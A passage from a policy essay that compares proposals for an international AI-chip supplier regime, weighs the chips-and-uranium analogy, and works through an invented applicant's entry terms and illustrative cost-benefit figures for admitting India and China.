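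Scher and colleagues cite the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) and COCOM as precedents for refusing sales to outsiders. They say these agreements show that governments can adopt such measures, but not that the measures would work in this case. They concede that the political will is absent. Their design is closest to Russia's inclusion in Wassenaar, because it would include the difficult state from the beginning, but its rules would be far stricter than Wassenaar's.

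Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a similar halt, with a global chip registry and production quotas. They name Wassenaar among their models, but it is a discouraging precedent because Russia's vetoes have blocked the kind of updates a chip list would need.

| Proposal | Who belongs | Condition of entry | Enforcement | Precedent |
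|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Allies with chip industries | Shared controls on China | End-user checks; need for American tools | Wassenaar, as a system to replace |
| Just Security | Six allied suppliers | Matching controls on machines | Trade benefits; the MATCH Act | COCOM |
| MATCH Act | No club; allies copy American rules | Matching controls within 150 to 240 days | American control of the ally's exports | Battle Act, in Just Security's comparison |
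| Belfield | States that pass safety checks, probably without China at first | Safety rules and chip tracking | Loss of access to new chips | NPT and its inspectors |
| O'Keefe | Allies first, then most willing states | Three commitments | Inspection, peer review, expulsion | COCOM, NPT |
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China, then as many states as possible | Declared chips and limits on training | Monitoring, sanctions, disruption | NPT, NSG, COCOM and arms-control treaties |

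### Chips and uranium

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that governments treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium, and they point to the NSG and the Australia Group. They argue that the amount of compute largely determines what an AI system can do, much as the amount of fissile material affects a bomb's yield. The comparison is useful, but five differences affect how well a supplier regime would work.

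Governments do not agree that advanced AI is dangerous. Members of the nuclear regime argued about who should follow the rules, but few doubted that the spread of nuclear weapons was dangerous. O'Keefe also concedes that chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. One reply is that members need to agree on a list, not on the reasons for it. For example, Australia Group members can apply a technical limit to fermenters without debating each buyer's views on risk.

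This reply works only while the limit means something. The MTCR's weight and range limits have lasted for decades because they describe a missile's military use. Limits on compute go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years:

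10²⁴ ÷ 3⁵ ≈ 4 × 10²¹

That is below the level their inspectors would check. Members would have to keep tightening the limit, and under a consensus rule any one of them could block this. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their technical body change limits at once for 30 days, after which either the United States or China could reject the change. They would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, which no supplier regime has tried to do on this scale.

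**A few companies control the supply.** Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item on the NSG's list, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. A handful of governments could therefore run a chip regime. The comparison is inexact because the NSG items are finished goods and the chip figures are for production steps, but the difference is large enough to matter.

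If chip supply is so concentrated that nobody outside a regime can supply a refused buyer, the members can more easily turn buyers away and have little reason to offer anyone a vote. The counterargument is that rival suppliers may emerge, and that members would get better terms by bargaining early, while an applicant still needs them, as Brazil did. But a government that expects to catch up soon has good reason to wait.

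Chips lose their value in a few years, whereas enriched uranium lasts and the reactors China built in Pakistan will run for decades. Belfield argues that the best chips are hard to stockpile because newer ones soon make them uncompetitive. This would strengthen a regime, because an expelled member would fall behind as its chips aged, and any exemptions that members made for chips at entry would matter less each year, unlike the exemption for the Chashma-2 reactor.

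Old chips can still run trained models, however, and a large enough stock of them can train new ones. Chip-making machines also last much longer than chips. The Dutch export rule came late, which let China stockpile older Dutch machines that are still producing chips years later. Scher and colleagues are right to treat machines more strictly than chips, and a regime that grandfathered machines would repeat the NSG's mistake.

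Unlike missiles, AI chips can be used remotely, so a company can train a model on chips it rents in another country. A no-undercut rule that covered only sales would leave this route open. Renting is easier to police than exporting if the provider knows who its customer is, because the provider can end the service, whereas an exporter cannot recall a reactor. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute (2026)*, export controls assume that officials can check end use, detect diversion and stop refused buyers from renting, but do not themselves provide the means to do so.

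The draft by Scher and colleagues would let non-parties rent chips in member countries under monitoring, but would leave room to forbid such rentals. Its threshold of 16 H100s is far below the 750 in the American rule on rented compute. Even a strict rule on rented compute would not cover finished models. *Sovereign by necessity (2026)* describes a letter under American export law that required licences before any foreign person could receive one company's Mythos and Fable models.

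Some governments want to keep a lead. A state can meet a safety condition by changing its conduct, but it can meet a condition that it stay behind only by giving up its ambitions. Much of the current American case is for keeping other states behind. Anthropic, an American AI company with Chinese competitors, has argued for chip controls on the ground that the first nation to build powerful AI will gain "a decisive strategic advantage". The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) would apply the same condition to friendly states, recommending partnerships with the UAE and Saudi Arabia with safeguards to ensure that neither overtakes the United States in compute.

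*AI Frontiers' America First Meets Safety First* replies that rivalry need not prevent cooperation. American and Soviet companies competed to sell nuclear power to developing countries while their governments signed arms-control agreements, and the Soviet Union helped to found the NSG. This is a good example, but those agreements generally limited both sides. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, for instance, allowed each the same number of defensive sites, whereas the allied plans would limit only China.

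Middle powers may not accept a permanent lead either. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75 percent and argues that middle powers could build leading models together. Belfield thought allies would find a joint project without the United States hard to sustain, partly because several depend on American defence. The possibility still gives them leverage when they ask for a vote.

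### An invented applicant

This example uses invented numbers and assumes that all chips are equally powerful to show what entry terms might contain. A refused state owns 100,000 controlled chips and makes 50,000 a year. It keeps 35,000 of the new chips at home and exports 15,000, including 5,000 to a buyer that a member has refused.

| Chips | Number | Terms of entry |
|---|---|---|
| In its own data centres | 80,000 | Declare by site and serial number; keep |
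| In data centres that serve foreign customers | 20,000 | Declare with the customers' names; keep |
| Yearly output for home use | 35,000 | Register as made |
| Yearly exports to buyers that no member has refused | 10,000 | Continue |
| Yearly exports to the refused buyer | 5,000 | Finish one year of signed orders, then stop |

The applicant's declaration should cover its factories and unfinished contracts as well as its chips. If members insist on confiscating smuggled chips, the applicant will probably leave them off the register, and inspections will start with a false total. An amnesty for declared chips would reward past smuggling but give members an accurate count. It should not extend to undeclared chips found later.

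The exemption for the refused buyer should name the contract, the quantity and the last delivery date, as China's reactor sales to Pakistan show. If the applicant has a general agreement on "future cooperation" with that buyer, members should state in writing that the agreement exempts no sales. They should exempt only contracts signed by the day of application, so that the applicant cannot add exempt contracts while members deliberate.

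From the second year, the no-undercut rule applies to the 5,000 chips. The existing regimes require only consultation, so stopping the sale would take a stronger rule that requires the refusing member's consent. The rule would also have to cover the 20,000 chips that serve foreign customers, or the buyer could rent chips instead of buying them.

In return, members agree to approve up to 40,000 chips a year for the applicant's declared data centres, as long as inspections go well. They do not promise chip-making machines. Suppose a chip is useful for four years, so that the original 100,000 have dropped out of use by the end of that time. The applicant's supply over the four years would then be:

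| | Own chips kept at home | Imported chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| If it stays out | 4 × 35,000 = 140,000 | 0 | 140,000 |
| If it joins | 35,000 + 3 × 40,000 = 155,000 | 4 × 40,000 = 160,000 | 315,000 |

The applicant more than doubles its computing power, and it keeps the chips it would have sold to the refused buyer. From the second year, half of its new chips are imports, so members could do it real damage by suspending deliveries, leverage they did not have over China's reactor industry.

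The bargain looks less attractive from the members' side. Over four years they supply 160,000 chips and stop the sale of 15,000, nearly eleven for each one stopped. The trade makes sense only if the refused buyer is very dangerous or if the members also value the inspections. They could offer fewer chips, but the applicant would then have less reason to join.

### India and China

The members' inequality applies to both countries in the same invented units, with three worrying buyers and 10 units of harm for each success.

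India does not make AI chips that could replace Nvidia's, so limiting its own sales would change little. It would contribute mainly by stopping others from routing chips through its territory. If that lowered each buyer's chance of getting chips by 0.05, members would gain 3 × 0.05 × 10 = 1.5. India can already buy most chips without a licence, so members would lose little by giving it access, say 0.5. They should therefore admit India only if they put the loss from its veto below 1. As an adherent, India could bring most of the same gain without a veto.

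India would probably prefer a seat, since membership could add a vote and status to the access it already has. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) has recommended more favourable treatment for India within a system of country tiers, which would improve its access without giving it a vote. The allied plans would not include India as a founder because it is not among Just Security's six suppliers. O'Keefe's plan would suit India better, provided it accepted safety rules at home.

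China's case depends on the date and the regime's purpose. China now needs nearly all its own chips, so its restraint might also be worth only 1.5, far less than the loss of 9 in the earlier example (5 from access and 4 from the veto). If Huawei had a large surplus by 2030, the gain could rise to 12, and admitting China would be worthwhile. But members who wanted to stay ahead of China would count every chip they sold it as a loss. If that raised the loss from access from 5 to 10, the total loss would be 14, and they would keep China out even though it had become an important supplier.

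Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, China's main contribution would be to limit its own training runs. If this cut its chance of building a catastrophic system from 0.3 to 0.1, admission would be worth the same cost of 14 to members that valued the harm at more than 70 units, since 0.2 × 70 = 14. Governments that see AI mainly as a source of military and economic power would value the harm much lower. Members would also have to believe that nobody else would build such a system and that China would keep its promise.
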